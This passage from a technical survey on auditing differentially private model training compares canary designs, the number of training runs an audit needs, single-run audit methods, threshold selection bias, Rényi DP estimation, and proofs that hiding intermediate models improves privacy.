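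The likely cause is overfitting. As Yoon and colleagues describe their procedure, they fit the query to the trained models and then score those same models. An MNIST image has 784 adjustable pixels and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 adjustable values, more than enough to separate 256 models partly by their random noise, whether or not the canary affected them. Their other gains from fitted queries have the same weakness. Fitting the query is still a sound idea, and an auditor could test it properly by fitting the query on one group of models and scoring another.

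In one part of the experiment that avoids this problem, Yoon and colleagues used a pre-trained starting point with the ordinary score, the loss on the canary itself, and obtained 6.83 on MNIST and 5.31 on CIFAR-10. These results, also from full-batch training, support those of Annamalai and De Cristofaro.

### What full-batch training leaves out

A full-batch audit cannot test the privacy that random batches add, which accounts for much of the guarantee in a typical proof. It also cannot reveal errors in how the code draws its batches, such as shuffling the data when the proof assumes Poisson sampling.

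Annamalai and De Cristofaro chose full batches because the Gaussian error curve then fits the proof. With sampling, the curve has no simple formula, so auditors must approximate it numerically, which makes the audit looser and requires more models. In their survey, Annamalai and colleagues name the lack of tight privacy analyses for sampling schemes such as shuffling as one of the main obstacles to tight audits. Sampling may also change how much the final model leaks relative to the proved bound, because the effect of a canary that appears in only some batches is mixed with the noise and gradients from all the other batches. Audits with gradient canaries, covered in a later section, have found a considerable gap in this case.

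Modi and colleagues provide a recent comparison with Poisson sampling in the baseline runs for their filtering defence. For each audit, they trained 400 small convolutional networks, all starting from the same ordinary random parameters. These networks were more accurate than those in the full-batch audits, at about 71% on CIFAR-10 and 98.6% on MNIST. The table gives the audited ε at a proved ε of 10 for three kinds of canary.

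| Canary | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled training image | 2.45 | 0.47 |
| Image altered until the model predicts a chosen wrong class | 3.03 | 1.14 |
| ClipBKD | 3.46 | 2.93 |

The number of models doesn't explain this gap. A perfect attack with 400 models should give more than 7, and Modi and colleagues got only a slightly better result when they used 1,000 models for an MNIST audit. The choice of canary matters a lot, especially on CIFAR-10, where ClipBKD gave six times the value of a mislabelled image.

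Random batches may not be the main reason for the lower values either. The best MNIST result here, 3.46, is almost the same as the 3.41 that Annamalai and De Cristofaro obtained with full batches and a random starting point, although they used a different canary. To separate the effect of the batches from that of the starting point, an auditor would have to repeat the experiment with random batches and a pre-trained starting point.

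### Optimising many canaries at once

ClipBKD and blank images are canaries based on guesses about what a model will remember. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (Boglioni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead searches for good canaries by computing how a change to each pixel would alter the final model. This is called a metagradient because it is a gradient taken through the whole training process.

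A good canary has a low loss if the model trained on it and a high loss otherwise. Boglioni and colleagues begin with 1,000 images and repeat the following steps.

1. Split the canaries at random into two halves.
2. Train a small network without privacy on the ordinary data plus one half.
3. Compare the network's loss on the two halves, and compute how each pixel of each canary affected the difference.
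4. Adjust the pixels to widen the gap, then draw a new split and a new random starting point.

Changing the splits and starting points keeps the canaries from working for only one run. Boglioni and colleagues then use the finished canaries to audit other, larger models trained with DP-SGD. This keeps the compute-heavy search separate from the audit and avoids the flaw in Yoon and colleagues' procedure.

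Each audit uses a single training run. The auditor includes a random half of the canaries in the training data and afterwards guesses which ones were included. The table gives the average audited ε over five runs at a proved ε of 8, using the better of the two scoring methods that Boglioni and colleagues tried.

| Dataset and starting point | Random training images | Mislabelled images | Optimised canaries |
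|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, from scratch | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10, pre-trained | 0.69 | 0.63 | 1.21 |
| MNIST, from scratch | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| MNIST, pre-trained | 0.32 | 0.10 | 1.47 |

The optimised canaries clearly outperformed the usual ones at this level, but did so inconsistently at a proved ε of 1, where the noise hides most of the signal. Pre-training again increased the audited ε, this time in a different kind of audit. The values are low partly because of the single-run method, so they are more useful for comparing canaries than for judging how much a final model leaks.

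Boglioni and colleagues also tried a simpler method, optimising images to have the largest possible gradient norm on a stand-in model. These images beat the metagradient canaries on CIFAR-10, matched them on CIFAR-100 and did worse on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. ClipBKD, the strongest canary in Modi and colleagues' table, was ineffective here because it was designed to produce one canary, and a single-run audit needs hundreds. An auditor therefore has to decide how many canaries to plant before choosing which kind.

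### The best results so far

At a proved ε of 10, the highest audited ε without tampered weights is 8.06, for a network in which only the last layer was trained privately. For whole networks trained with full batches, the highest credible figures are 7.41 on MNIST and 7.01 on CIFAR-10, which Annamalai and De Cristofaro obtained with only 100 training records. They obtained 6.48 on MNIST with 30,000 records and 4.96 on CIFAR-10 with 25,000, and Yoon and colleagues' audits with the ordinary score gave 6.83 and 5.31. All of these figures come from a pre-trained starting point and are not corrected for the choice of threshold. With random batches and an ordinary starting point, the highest values among the audits described here are 3.46 and 2.93.

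## How many training runs does an audit need before its number can be trusted?

An end-to-end auditor sees only the finished model, so each training run gives her one score per canary. With 200 runs, she has 100 scores from models trained with the canary and 100 from models trained without it. She estimates two error rates from these scores, and the uncertainty in those estimates limits the ε she can report, however good her attack is.

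Most audits report results at 95% confidence. As *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) explains, this means that if auditors repeated the whole audit many times, the audited ε would exceed the true ε in at most 5% of the repetitions. It does not mean that a particular system has a 95% chance of leaking at least the audited amount.

### The ceiling set by the number of runs

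An attack that makes no mistakes in R runs with the canary and R runs without it may still have true error rates above zero. If it errs with probability p, the chance of seeing no errors in R runs is (1 − p)^R, or about e^(−pR). The usual method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, rules out any p for which this chance is below 2.5%, because the two error rates share a 5% allowance. Solving e^(−pR) = 0.025 gives p = ln(40)/R, so each error rate could still be as high as about 3.7/R.

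For R = 100, the upper bound on both error rates is 3.6%, and the direct formula gives

audited ε = ln((1 − 0.036)/0.036) ≈ 3.3.

With the direct formula and 100 training runs on each of the two neighboring datasets, no attack can demonstrate an ε above about 3.3. Ten times as many runs raise this ceiling by only about 2.3. Demonstrating an ε of 8 takes about 11,000 runs per dataset, and an ε of 10 takes about 81,000.

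These figures assume an attack that never makes mistakes, which is impossible against a private mechanism. Consider a Gaussian mechanism with μ = 2, whose ε is 10 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Its ε is this high because some outputs are at least e¹⁰ times more likely with the canary than without it. These outputs occur in about one in 30,000 runs with the canary and one in a billion without it, so an auditor with 1,000 runs will almost certainly not see one.

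The table shows roughly what the best possible attack on this mechanism would typically demonstrate, with the threshold fixed in advance.

| Runs a side | Ceiling of the direct formula | Typical result, direct formula | Typical result, Gaussian conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 8.8 |
| 10,000 | 7.9 | 4.4 | 9.6 |

### What the Gaussian assumption adds

The Gaussian conversion does better because it infers the tails from the middle of the curve, where errors are common. If an attack makes no errors in 100 runs on each side, the conversion gives an ε of about 21 instead of 3.3.

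If the assumed shape is wrong, extra runs do not correct the mistake. For example, a program that outputs one bit indicating whether the canary was in the data, and is right 99% of the time, has a true ε of ln 99, or about 4.6. In 100 runs with the canary and 100 without, it would typically make one error in each set. The direct formula would then give 2.9 and the Gaussian conversion about 18. More runs would make the Gaussian figure worse, raising it towards 30 as the confidence bounds narrowed.

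Random batches also change the shape of the curve. In a single training step that uses a random half of the data, the canary is missing from the batch half the time and then leaves no trace in the output. An attack with few false alarms will therefore miss the canary in about half the runs, however little noise the program adds, whereas a Gaussian curve implies no such minimum miss rate. The effect largely averages out over many steps, and Dorseuil and colleagues consider μ-GDP a good approximation for DP-SGD as a whole. An auditor who knows the sampling rate can also replace the Gaussian curve with the one from the privacy proof, as Nasr and colleagues did in their step-by-step audit. But the proof's curve only limits what an attacker can achieve, and a final model's actual curve may have a different shape.

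### Testing several canaries in each model

The width of a standard confidence interval shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many models. An auditor could try to save computation by planting K canaries in each model and testing them all. But if she compares models trained with K canaries to models trained with none, the datasets differ in K records, so she is testing a much weaker guarantee of about Kε.

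Pillutla, Andrew and colleagues, in *Unleashing the Power of Randomization in Auditing Differentially Private ML* (2023), avoid this problem by drawing all the canaries at random from the same distribution. In each trial, the auditor trains one model with K canaries and another with K − 1 of them, so the datasets are still neighbours. She tests all K canaries on the first model, and tests the second on new canaries from the same distribution that were not in its training data. Because the canaries are interchangeable, each new one can stand in for the canary she left out.

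If the K tests on a model were independent, they would be as informative as K separate runs. They are correlated, so Pillutla and colleagues measure the correlation and adjust the interval for it. On a Gaussian mechanism, their method needed up to 16 times fewer runs than the standard one. The randomness of the canaries also acts as extra noise, which slightly lowers the leakage the audit can detect.

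### Audits from a single run

Steinke and colleagues reduced the number of runs to one. Their audit works as follows.

1. Choose m canaries and flip a fair coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data.
2. Train one model on the chosen canaries and the ordinary data.
3. Score every canary, for example by the final model's loss on it.
4. Guess "in" for the canaries that look most like training examples and "out" for those that look least like them. Make no guess about the rest.
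5. Count the correct guesses.

If δ = 0, the earlier limit on guessing accuracy, e^ε/(1 + e^ε), applies to each guess, even given the results of the others. The auditor is therefore no more likely to get at least a given number of r guesses right than to get at least that many heads in r tosses of a coin that lands heads with that probability. She can reject any ε that would make her score too unlikely. With 100 guesses, all correct, she can demonstrate an ε of about 3.5 at 95% confidence. There is still a maximum ε she can demonstrate, but she can now raise it by adding canaries instead of training more models. In an ideal case with a true ε of 4 and 10,000 guesses, the audited ε is 3.87.

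The method's lower bound on ε is much weaker when δ is above zero. A small δ allows a program to expose each record with a tiny probability, so a contrived program could expose many records in one run and none in the others. An auditor with a single run can't rule this out, so the theorem has to allow for it. Steinke and colleagues give the example of a Gaussian mechanism with 100,000 canaries and a true ε of 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵. With 1,510 guesses, the ideal number, 1,439 were correct and the audited ε was only 2.675.

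They also audited a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 gradient canaries and every training step visible. The audited ε was 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5 for proved values of 1, 2, 4 and 8. At a proved ε of 8, the canaries reduced the model's accuracy from 78% to 76%.

Single-run audits are weaker when the auditor can only plant images and inspect the final model. With full access, adding canaries steadily improved the results. With the final model alone, too few canaries gave too little evidence, and too many exceeded what the network could memorise. Adding ordinary training data made the final-model audit much looser but had no effect with full access. Steinke and colleagues could not tell whether the attack was weak or the proof was loose in this setting. The audits by Boglioni and colleagues in the previous section show roughly how large the gap is, since even with optimised canaries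 they reached an audited ε of at most 1.47 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, against a proved ε of 8.

### Getting more from one run

Saeed Mahloujifar and colleagues kept the same guessing game in 2024 but changed the statistics. They test the score against a whole trade-off curve instead of a single (ε, δ) pair, an approach known as f-DP, of which Gaussian DP is a special case. Dorseuil and colleagues applied both methods to the same training runs and guesses. At a proved ε of 8, the audited ε rose from 3.57 with the original method to 5.18 with the new one. (Both figures are too high for a reason explained below.)

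Canaries can also interfere with one another. Xiang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission*, compare each canary to a bit sent through a noisy channel. Suppose a program adds Gaussian noise to a sum of vectors with d coordinates. With up to d canaries, the auditor can give each its own coordinate, with its own noise, so each guess is a separate experiment. If there are far more canaries than coordinates, they have to share noise, and each guess is affected by other canaries. They prove that this interference raises the lowest error rate an attacker can achieve. They conclude that a single-run audit works well only if there are enough canaries for a narrow confidence interval and the program draws at least one independent noise value per canary.

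A neural network has millions of parameters, each with its own noise value. A gradient canary can occupy one parameter by itself, but a planted image affects many parameters, including those that other images affect, so an end-to-end auditor cannot separate her canaries in the same way.

When the guesses are independent, an error rate clearly below the best possible attacker's refutes the guarantee. Under 1-GDP, for example, even the best attacker guesses wrong 31% of the time. Results were almost tight in simulations that gave each canary its own coordinate. Xiang, Wang and Wang also recreated the fault in Backpropagation Clipping and audited it with full access. Their method detected a violation at every claimed ε they tried, from 1 to 16, while Steinke and colleagues' method detected it only when the claimed ε was small.

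*Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to guesses that depend on one another. It also corrects how earlier methods treat canaries the auditor makes no guess about. An auditor who scores a very large number of canaries and guesses only about the most extreme one will probably be right even if the program is quite private. Earlier methods treat that guess like any other, which makes their lower bounds on ε looser than necessary. The new method calculates how accurate a guess could be at each position in the ranking of scores under the assumed curve.

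The method of Steinke and colleagues was already tight for Laplace noise, which needs no δ. The correction also made single-run audits tight for Gaussian noise and for a Gaussian mechanism that first discards a random half of its inputs. In both Gaussian tests, however, the auditor knew and used the correct curve. The corrected method also beat its predecessors on DP-SGD, but in tests where the auditor inserted gradient canaries and saw every step. Neither paper tests a final model with planted images, and Dorseuil and colleagues describe single-run audits as not yet tight in that setting.

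### Choosing the threshold after seeing the scores

A Clopper-Pearson interval is valid for a threshold the auditor fixed beforehand. Many auditors instead choose whichever threshold gives the highest ε on the same scores, so their results are partly due to luck.

Every threshold on a Gaussian curve gives the same μ when the error rates are exact, but not when they are estimated from a limited number of runs. Auditors who use the Gaussian conversion have sometimes relied on the exact case to defend picking the threshold that gives the highest audited value. Dorseuil and colleagues measured the effect of this practice by simulating 10,000 audits of a mechanism with μ = 2, using the best possible attack. The audited value exceeded the true one in 8.9% of the audits with 1,000 runs a side and in 19.4% with 10,000, when it should have done so in at most 5%. More runs made the problem worse because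 the intervals became narrower while the auditor still picked the threshold with the highest value.

They compare several valid alternatives. An auditor can choose the threshold on some of the models and compute the result on the others, as Jagielski and colleagues did, but this leaves fewer models for the result. She can fix a list of thresholds in advance and require a higher confidence level for each. She can also use the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which gives one margin of error that holds for all thresholds. With 500 runs on each side, this margin adds about six percentage points to both error rates, which makes it useless for attacks that depend on very rare false alarms. Finally, K-fold selection divides the scores into five parts and uses each part in turn to choose the threshold for the other four. It reports the best of the five results, corrected for the five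 attempts.

Dorseuil and colleagues also repeated several well-known audits and recomputed their results with these methods. The table gives the average audited ε over 16 repetitions, first with the original threshold or number of guesses and then with the best valid method. A later section describes the gradient-canary audit of the final model, which is by Tudor Cebere and colleagues.

| Audit | Proved ε = 1 | Proved ε = 4 | Highest proved ε shown |
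|---|---|---|---|
| Final model, last layer trained privately | 0.63 → 0.16 | 3.47 → 2.74 | 9.14 → 8.06 (at 10) |
| Final model, gradient canary | 0.72 → 0.49 | 3.31 → 3.01 | 7.11 → 6.60 (at 8) |
| Every step visible, step-by-step scores | 0.54 → 0.04 | 3.11 → 1.84 | 6.83 → 5.38 (at 8) |
| One run, original method | 0.55 → 0.36 | 2.04 → 1.67 | 3.57 → 3.09 (at 8) |
| One run, f-DP method | 0.70 → 0.47 | 2.69 → 2.13 | 5.18 → 4.39 (at 8) |

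The last-layer audit's result fell by 74% at a proved ε of 1 but by only 12% at 10. It is still nearly tight at 10 but shows almost no privacy loss at 1. The gradient-canary audit's result fell less, by 32% at a proved ε of 1 and 7% at 8, probably because each audit used 5,000 runs instead of 1,000. The step-by-step audit's result fell the most. Its original result at a proved ε of 1 also varied so much between repetitions (average 0.54, standard deviation 0.62) that a single repetition would have meant little.

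Selection bias accounts for only part of these drops. The valid methods are also very conservative. In the simulations, their estimates exceeded the true value in fewer than 0.5% of audits, when 5% would have been acceptable. A tighter method could therefore recover some of the difference. K-fold selection raised the estimate from the one audit in the study that had been valid from the start, the ClipBKD audit by Jagielski and colleagues, from 0.69 to 0.88 at a proved ε of 4.

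Choosing the "best valid method" in the table also requires hindsight. An auditor has to commit to one method before seeing her scores, since picking the highest of several valid results is another form of selection. Dorseuil and colleagues recommend K-fold selection as a reasonable default, but for the last-layer audit it would have given her 0.09 instead of 0.16 at a proved ε of 1.

The uncorrected figures are still informative as estimates of leakage. But a regulator who treats any result above the claimed ε as a violation could wrongly accuse up to one in five correct systems if the attack is strong enough to reach the true ε.

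### Auditing Rényi differential privacy

Many DP-SGD proofs first establish a guarantee in Rényi DP and only then convert it to ε and δ. Rényi DP limits an average over all outputs. For an order α above 1 (unrelated to the false positive rate), it requires

(1/(α − 1)) · ln E[(P(x)/Q(x))^α] ≤ ε_α,

where P and Q are the output distributions for two neighbouring datasets and the average is over outputs x drawn from Q. Higher orders give more weight to rare, revealing outputs. A μ-GDP mechanism satisfies this with ε_α = αμ²/2, so μ = 2 gives a value of 4 at order 2.

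In *Optimal Guarantees for Auditing Rényi Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Kim, Varshney and Alabi (2026) estimate this quantity directly, without assuming a Gaussian curve. They follow the set-up of Annamalai and De Cristofaro, with a pre-trained starting point, full batches and a blank image as the canary. They collect 500 final-model losses from training with the canary and 500 from training without it. They then train a small neural network to find the function of the loss that best separates the two groups, as measured by a formula whose maximum equals the Rényi divergence up to a known factor. The table compares their results at order 2 with those of the earlier method, converted to the same scale.

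| Proved value at order 2 | MNIST, earlier method | MNIST, new method | CIFAR-10, earlier method | CIFAR-10, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 2.01 | 2.13 | 2.46 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 5.32 | 2.65 | 6.61 | 2.75 |

The new method gives higher values when the proved value is small, but much lower values when the proved value is large. At high privacy loss, the average depends on outputs so rare that 500 losses are unlikely to include them. At order 1.25, which gives these outputs less weight, the new method gave higher values throughout.

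The values that Kim and colleagues call lower bounds are better read as estimates. For 95% confidence, the simplest bound in the paper requires subtracting ln(1/0.05)/(α − 1) from the estimate. That is 3.0 at order 2 and 12 at order 1.25, more than any reported value, so none would remain above zero. The spread of the results also supports this reading. On MNIST, the estimate was 0.202 ± 0.142 for a proved value of 0.25, so its range extends well above what the mechanism can leak.

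A second theorem gives a confidence interval for the neural estimator. The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, and Kim and colleagues prove that no other estimator can do fundamentally better over the same class of functions. But the width includes a factor that can grow exponentially with the order and the range of the network's output. The reported results do not subtract this width.

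### What more runs cannot establish

More training runs bring the audited ε closer to the value a particular attack can demonstrate, but they do not produce an upper limit on leakage. Kim and colleagues note that no useful upper confidence bound on the Rényi divergence exists without further assumptions about the distribution of the privacy loss, because outputs too rare to appear in the sample could still dominate the average.

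The same problem affects ordinary DP. Imagine a program that is perfectly private except that, in one run in 10,000, it publishes the canary in full. At δ = 10⁻⁵ it violates DP for every ε, however large. An auditor who trains 1,000 models with the canary has a 90% chance of never seeing this happen. To have a 95% chance of seeing it even once, she would need about 30,000 models. A single case would still not be enough for the direct formula, since one leak in 30,000 runs is statistically compatible with a rate below 10⁻⁵. (An auditor who saw the record printed in the output would of course investigate, but an audit that reduces each model to its loss on the canary might not show it.)

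Ruling out such a program requires knowing how it works. A proof provides that knowledge if the code follows it, and so does the assumption of a Gaussian curve if the assumption is correct. No number of runs can provide either from the outputs alone.

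## When does hiding the intermediate models provably improve privacy?

Suppose a model has a single parameter and a loss whose gradients don't depend on the parameter's value. As in the earlier worked example, we train it for T = 100 steps with every record in every batch and a noise multiplier of σ = 10. We measure distance in pushes, where one push is the farthest a single record can move the parameter in one step, so the noise in each step has a standard deviation of 10 pushes.

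A canary that takes part in every step moves the final parameter by 100 pushes. The accumulated noise has a standard deviation of √100 · 10 = 100 pushes, so μ = 1, the same as in the full-release setting. Hiding the first 99 models does not improve privacy here, because the final parameter contains the sum of all the pushes and noise.

Now suppose the canary takes part only in the first step. An attacker who sees every model can measure the canary's push against the noise of that step alone, which gives μ = 0.1, while an attacker who sees only the last model must measure it against the noise of all 100 steps, which gives μ = 0.01. At δ = 10⁻⁵, ε falls from about 0.34 to about 0.03. Hiding the intermediate models helps here because the later steps add noise after the canary's last use.

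In real training, later steps can also shrink or magnify an early push, and a proof has to control this effect.

### Amplification by iteration

Feldman and colleagues require contractive steps, which never move two models further apart. Gradient steps on a convex loss can meet this requirement because the loss is bowl-shaped and at least as steep further out, so a step moves the outer of two models inwards at least as far as the inner one. To avoid overshooting, the learning rate must be at most 2/β, where β limits how fast the gradient can change.

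Their proof compares two training runs that are d pushes apart and use the same data from then on. Imagine closing the gap by hand, moving one model towards the other a little before each addition of noise. Moving it by a distance a costs αa²/(2σ²) in Rényi DP at order α, because noise of size σ partly hides a move of size a. Closing the whole gap at once costs d² in these units. Closing it in T equal moves costs T · (d/T)² = d²/T, and the contractive steps in between cannot reopen it. The final models therefore satisfy

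ε_α ≤ α · d² / (2Tσ²).

With d = 1 and T = 100, the bound is a hundredth of its value for a single step, which matches the drop in μ from 0.1 to 0.01 in the example. They match because, as Feldman and colleagues show, the worst case arises when the steps leave the gap unchanged.

For a single pass through n records, one per step, the theorem gives each record its own guarantee. In Rényi DP, the bound for the record at position t is n + 1 − t times smaller than the bound for the last record, which gains nothing. (In the constant-gradient example, noise from earlier steps would hide the last record too. But a contractive step can move all models to the same point and erase that noise, so a general proof cannot count on it.)

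A DP guarantee has to hold for every record, so the overall guarantee is set by the last record processed, which has no noise from later steps to protect it. Feldman and colleagues give two ways to improve it. The developer can stop training at a random step, which spreads the benefit over all positions, or use public data for the final steps, so that noise is added after every private record. Unlike amplification by sampling, neither method requires the order of the records to be random or secret.

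The theorem requires gradients of bounded length. Clipping enforces a bound, but clipped gradients need not be the gradients of any convex loss, so the steps may stop being contractive. Logistic regression on features of bounded length avoids this problem because its gradients are already bounded, and clipping at a large enough threshold C leaves them unchanged. *From Noisy Fixed-Point Iterations to Private ADMM for Centralized and Federated Learning* (Cyffers, Bellet and Basu, 2023) applies the same idea to other training methods with contractive updates, again for convex problems.

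### Strongly convex losses

Most training uses each record many times, and in that case convexity alone does not guarantee that hiding the intermediate models improves privacy. The loss in the opening example is linear, and therefore convex, yet a canary used at every step leaked as much through the final model as through the full sequence of models. The leakage keeps growing unless something shrinks the distance between the models trained with and without the canary.

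A strongly convex loss curves upwards by at least some positive amount λ in every direction, so a gradient step with a suitable learning rate η multiplies the distance between two models by at most c = 1 − ηλ, which is less than 1. Adding an L2 penalty on the parameters makes logistic regression strongly convex.

Suppose c = 0.9 in the one-parameter example. The canary still adds one push per step, but earlier pushes shrink, so the total never exceeds 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The noise from earlier steps shrinks too, so the standard deviation of the total noise settles at about 22.9. However long training continues, μ therefore levels off at 10/22.9 ≈ 0.44, which corresponds to an ε of about 1.7 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Composition gives μ = 1 after 100 steps and μ = 2 after 400.

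Composition would give μ = 0.44 after 19 steps, so the final model leaks as much as 19 steps whose intermediate models are released. In general, the limit is (1 + c)/(1 − c) such steps, or roughly 2/(ηλ). This count does not depend on the noise, so it is a useful unit for comparing bounds.

*Differential Privacy Dynamics of Langevin Diffusion and Noisy Gradient Descent* (Chourasia, Ye and Shokri, 2021) proved the first bound of this kind, for full-batch training on smooth, strongly convex losses. The bound grows in proportion to 1 − e^(−ηλT/2) and levels off at the privacy loss of 4/(ηλ) visible steps, or 40 steps in the example. It is lower than the composition bound only once T exceeds about 3.2/(ηλ).

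*Shifted Interpolation for Differential Privacy* (Bok, Su and Altschuler, 2024) gives an exact analysis for strongly convex losses with full batches. It constructs a third sequence of models that starts with one run and ends at the other, and uses it to bound the whole trade-off curve between the two error rates instead of a Rényi divergence. This improves earlier Rényi bounds by a factor of two, so a developer could halve the variance of the noise for the same guarantee, which cuts its standard deviation by about 29%.

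#### Small batches

*Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)* (Ye and Shokri, 2022) extends the strongly convex result to small batches. Its proof counts the privacy gained in the steps between two uses of a record, when noise is added but the record is not used. The obvious extension, which treats each batch as the whole dataset, ignores this gain. Its bound on the privacy loss also levels off at a very high value, because one record has a large effect on a small batch.

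One of their illustrations uses 50 records in batches of two, taken in a fixed order, with a learning rate of 0.02 and λ = 1. The table gives the Rényi DP bounds at order 10 after 100 passes, calculated from their formulas.

| Analysis | Bound after 100 passes |
|---|---|
| Composition | 5.0 |
| Obvious extension of the full-batch bound | 6.3 |
| Ye and Shokri, record in the last batch | 0.058 |
| Ye and Shokri, record in the first batch | 0.009 |

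Almost all of the 0.058 comes from the final use of the record, because only one step's noise hides that use. Ye and Shokri also cover randomly shuffled batches and batches newly drawn at each step. They note that the privacy loss under composition is small when training converges in a few passes.

A neural network's loss is not strongly convex, but training only the last layer with an L2 penalty can meet the conditions. Whether the bound then beats composition depends on the penalty. With full batches, η = 1 and λ = 0.001, the bound levels off at the privacy loss of about 2,000 visible steps, so a run of 10,000 steps gains a factor of five in Rényi DP and a run of 1,000 steps gains very little. In the last-layer audit described earlier, which reached 8.06 at a proved ε of 10, hiding the models can have gained only a little, even though the loss was convex.

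#### Noise drawn only once

For the same kind of model, *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (Watkins and Arora, 2026) analyses a method that relies much more heavily on keeping the intermediate models secret. It draws one random vector before training, adds it to every gradient and releases only the last model. Because the noise is the same in every step, an attacker who saw the intermediate models could subtract one update from the next and recover the exact difference between two gradients.

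The final model is still private because each possible noise vector leads to a different final model. The proof inverts this relation to compare how likely the two datasets are to produce a given output. It requires a minimum number of steps, proportional to L/λ times a logarithm, where L limits how fast the gradient can change. With more steps, the guarantee approaches the known guarantee for the exact minimum of the loss. Watkins and Arora prove this for regularised generalised linear models, including logistic regression, so the result does not apply to a full neural network.

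### Convex losses with a boundary

Even without strong convexity, hiding the intermediate models can provably improve privacy if the parameters are confined to a bounded region. *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Altschuler and Talwar) requires the parameters to stay in a convex region of diameter D. Whenever a step would leave the region, the algorithm moves the model back to the nearest point inside. This projection is contractive, meaning that it never moves two models farther apart.

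Two runs can then never be more than D apart, however long they have been training. The proof uses this to ignore everything before the last m steps:

1. Assume the worst at the start of those m steps, with the two models at opposite ends of the region.
2. Charge for the record's direct influence on the last m steps as if they were visible. This cost grows with m.
3. Close the initial gap with the noise of the same m steps, as in amplification by iteration. This cost falls as m grows.

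The best m balances the two costs and does not depend on T. Up to constant factors, the resulting bound is

ε_α ≲ (αL²/(n²σ²)) · min{T, nD/(Lη)},

where L is the maximum gradient length and σ is here the standard deviation of the noise added to the average gradient. Leakage grows as under composition until step nD/(Lη), roughly the time one record would need to push the model across the whole region, and then stops. The paper also constructs losses that leak this much, so no proof under the same assumptions can do better by more than a constant factor. (If the learning rate shrinks during training, the bound keeps growing after the threshold, but more slowly than composition.)

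The threshold is high for ordinary settings. With 60,000 records, gradient norms of at most 1, a learning rate of 1 and a region of diameter 5, it is about 300,000 steps, or 3,000 passes through the data in batches of 600. Abadi and colleagues' worked example had 10,000 steps, so this theorem would not improve the privacy guarantee for a run of that length, even with a convex loss.

### Why neural networks are harder

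A neural network's loss has many valleys, and two models on opposite sides of a ridge between them move apart when they follow their gradients, however close they start. Altschuler and Talwar point out that this breaks the contraction argument. Proofs that don't assume convexity therefore have to let the distance between the models grow, or stop tracking it.

Asoodeh and Diaz (2023), in *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge*, take the second course. They need neither convexity nor smoothness, and they allow clipping. They do require projection onto a bounded region. After any update, two models in the region are at most D + 2ηC apart. If the noise in one step is large enough to blur that distance, the step erases part of whatever the model retained from earlier data. Let θ be the δ, at the chosen ε, of a Gaussian mechanism that hides a shift of D + 2ηC with the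 noise of one step. If each record enters a batch with probability p, then δ for the final model never exceeds

pθ / (1 − (1 − p)θ).

A neural network can satisfy these conditions if the developer adds the projection, but the bound is useful only when the noise is comparable to the size of the whole region. One example in the paper has a region of diameter 3 and noise of standard deviation 1 in every parameter at every step. With p = 0.001 and ε = 3, δ levels off at about 0.0014. A single record can move the model by at most 0.04 per step, so by a rough calculation, composition would give a lower δ than this bound for the first 600 million steps.

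With more typical noise, the bound gives no useful guarantee. For η = C = 1, a noise multiplier of 1 and batches of 1,000, the noise in each parameter is 0.001. Even in a region of diameter 1, the noise from one step would have to hide a shift 3,000 times its size. θ is then practically 1, and so is the bound on δ. Asoodeh and Diaz also analyse a version that uses a penalty instead of projection, but could not show that its bound levels off.

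#### Letting the gap grow

In *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*, Chien and Li (2024) keep the gap-closing argument but let each step stretch the gap by a factor of up to 1 + ηL, where L again limits how fast the gradient can change. Noise in the last few steps can still close a gap of size D. But closing the gap over more steps soon stops helping, because any part left for later grows in the meantime.

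Their main illustration has five records, a region of diameter 1, a learning rate of 0.1 and L = 1. The table converts the limit under each assumption into a number of visible steps for full-batch training, first with their five records and then with 50,000, keeping everything else the same. The strongly convex row uses the exact result of Bok and colleagues, and the next two rows follow from Chien and Li's theorem. The last row counts only the noise in the final step and treats it as hiding a gap of size D. This argument, called output perturbation, works for any loss.

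| Assumption | Limit with 5 records | Limit with 50,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex loss (λ = 1) | 19 steps | 19 steps |
| Convex loss, bounded region | 50 steps | 500,000 steps |
| Smooth non-convex loss, bounded region | 85 steps | 3.3 billion steps |
| Any loss, output perturbation | 156 steps | 15.6 billion steps |

Composition gives the better bound for any run shorter than the limit. With more records, each one moves the model less, so composition adds less privacy loss per step, while the region stays the same size. Strong convexity avoids this problem because the largest possible gap then shrinks as each record's effect does. For non-convex losses, the theorem improves on output perturbation by a factor of nearly five with 50,000 records, but neither bound is useful for a run of realistic length.

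Chien and Li also relax the smoothness condition. They require only that the gradient be Hölder continuous, meaning that the gradients at two models differ by at most L times some power of the distance between the models, with an exponent between 0 and 1. This allows some sharp bends in the loss, but it does not cover the usual ReLU networks, whose gradients can jump where a unit switches on or off.

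Their one neural-network experiment trained a small two-layer network on the Iris dataset. They estimated L from random points around the models visited during training. This sampling can miss the steepest changes, so the resulting curve is not a guarantee, and they call the experiment "merely a proof of concept". They expect the constants to be large for real networks if the analysis treats all the parameters as one vector, so they suggest analyzing the network layer by layer.

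#### Batches in a fixed order

In *Privacy of the last iterate in cyclically-traversed DP-SGD on nonconvex composite losses*, Kong and Ribero (2024) aim for conditions closer to those in actual software. Their version of DP-SGD clips gradients and goes through the batches in the same order on every pass. The loss must be smooth, and the learning rate must be small compared with the loss's curvature. They measure how far the loss is from convex by the size of the quadratic term that must be added to make it convex.

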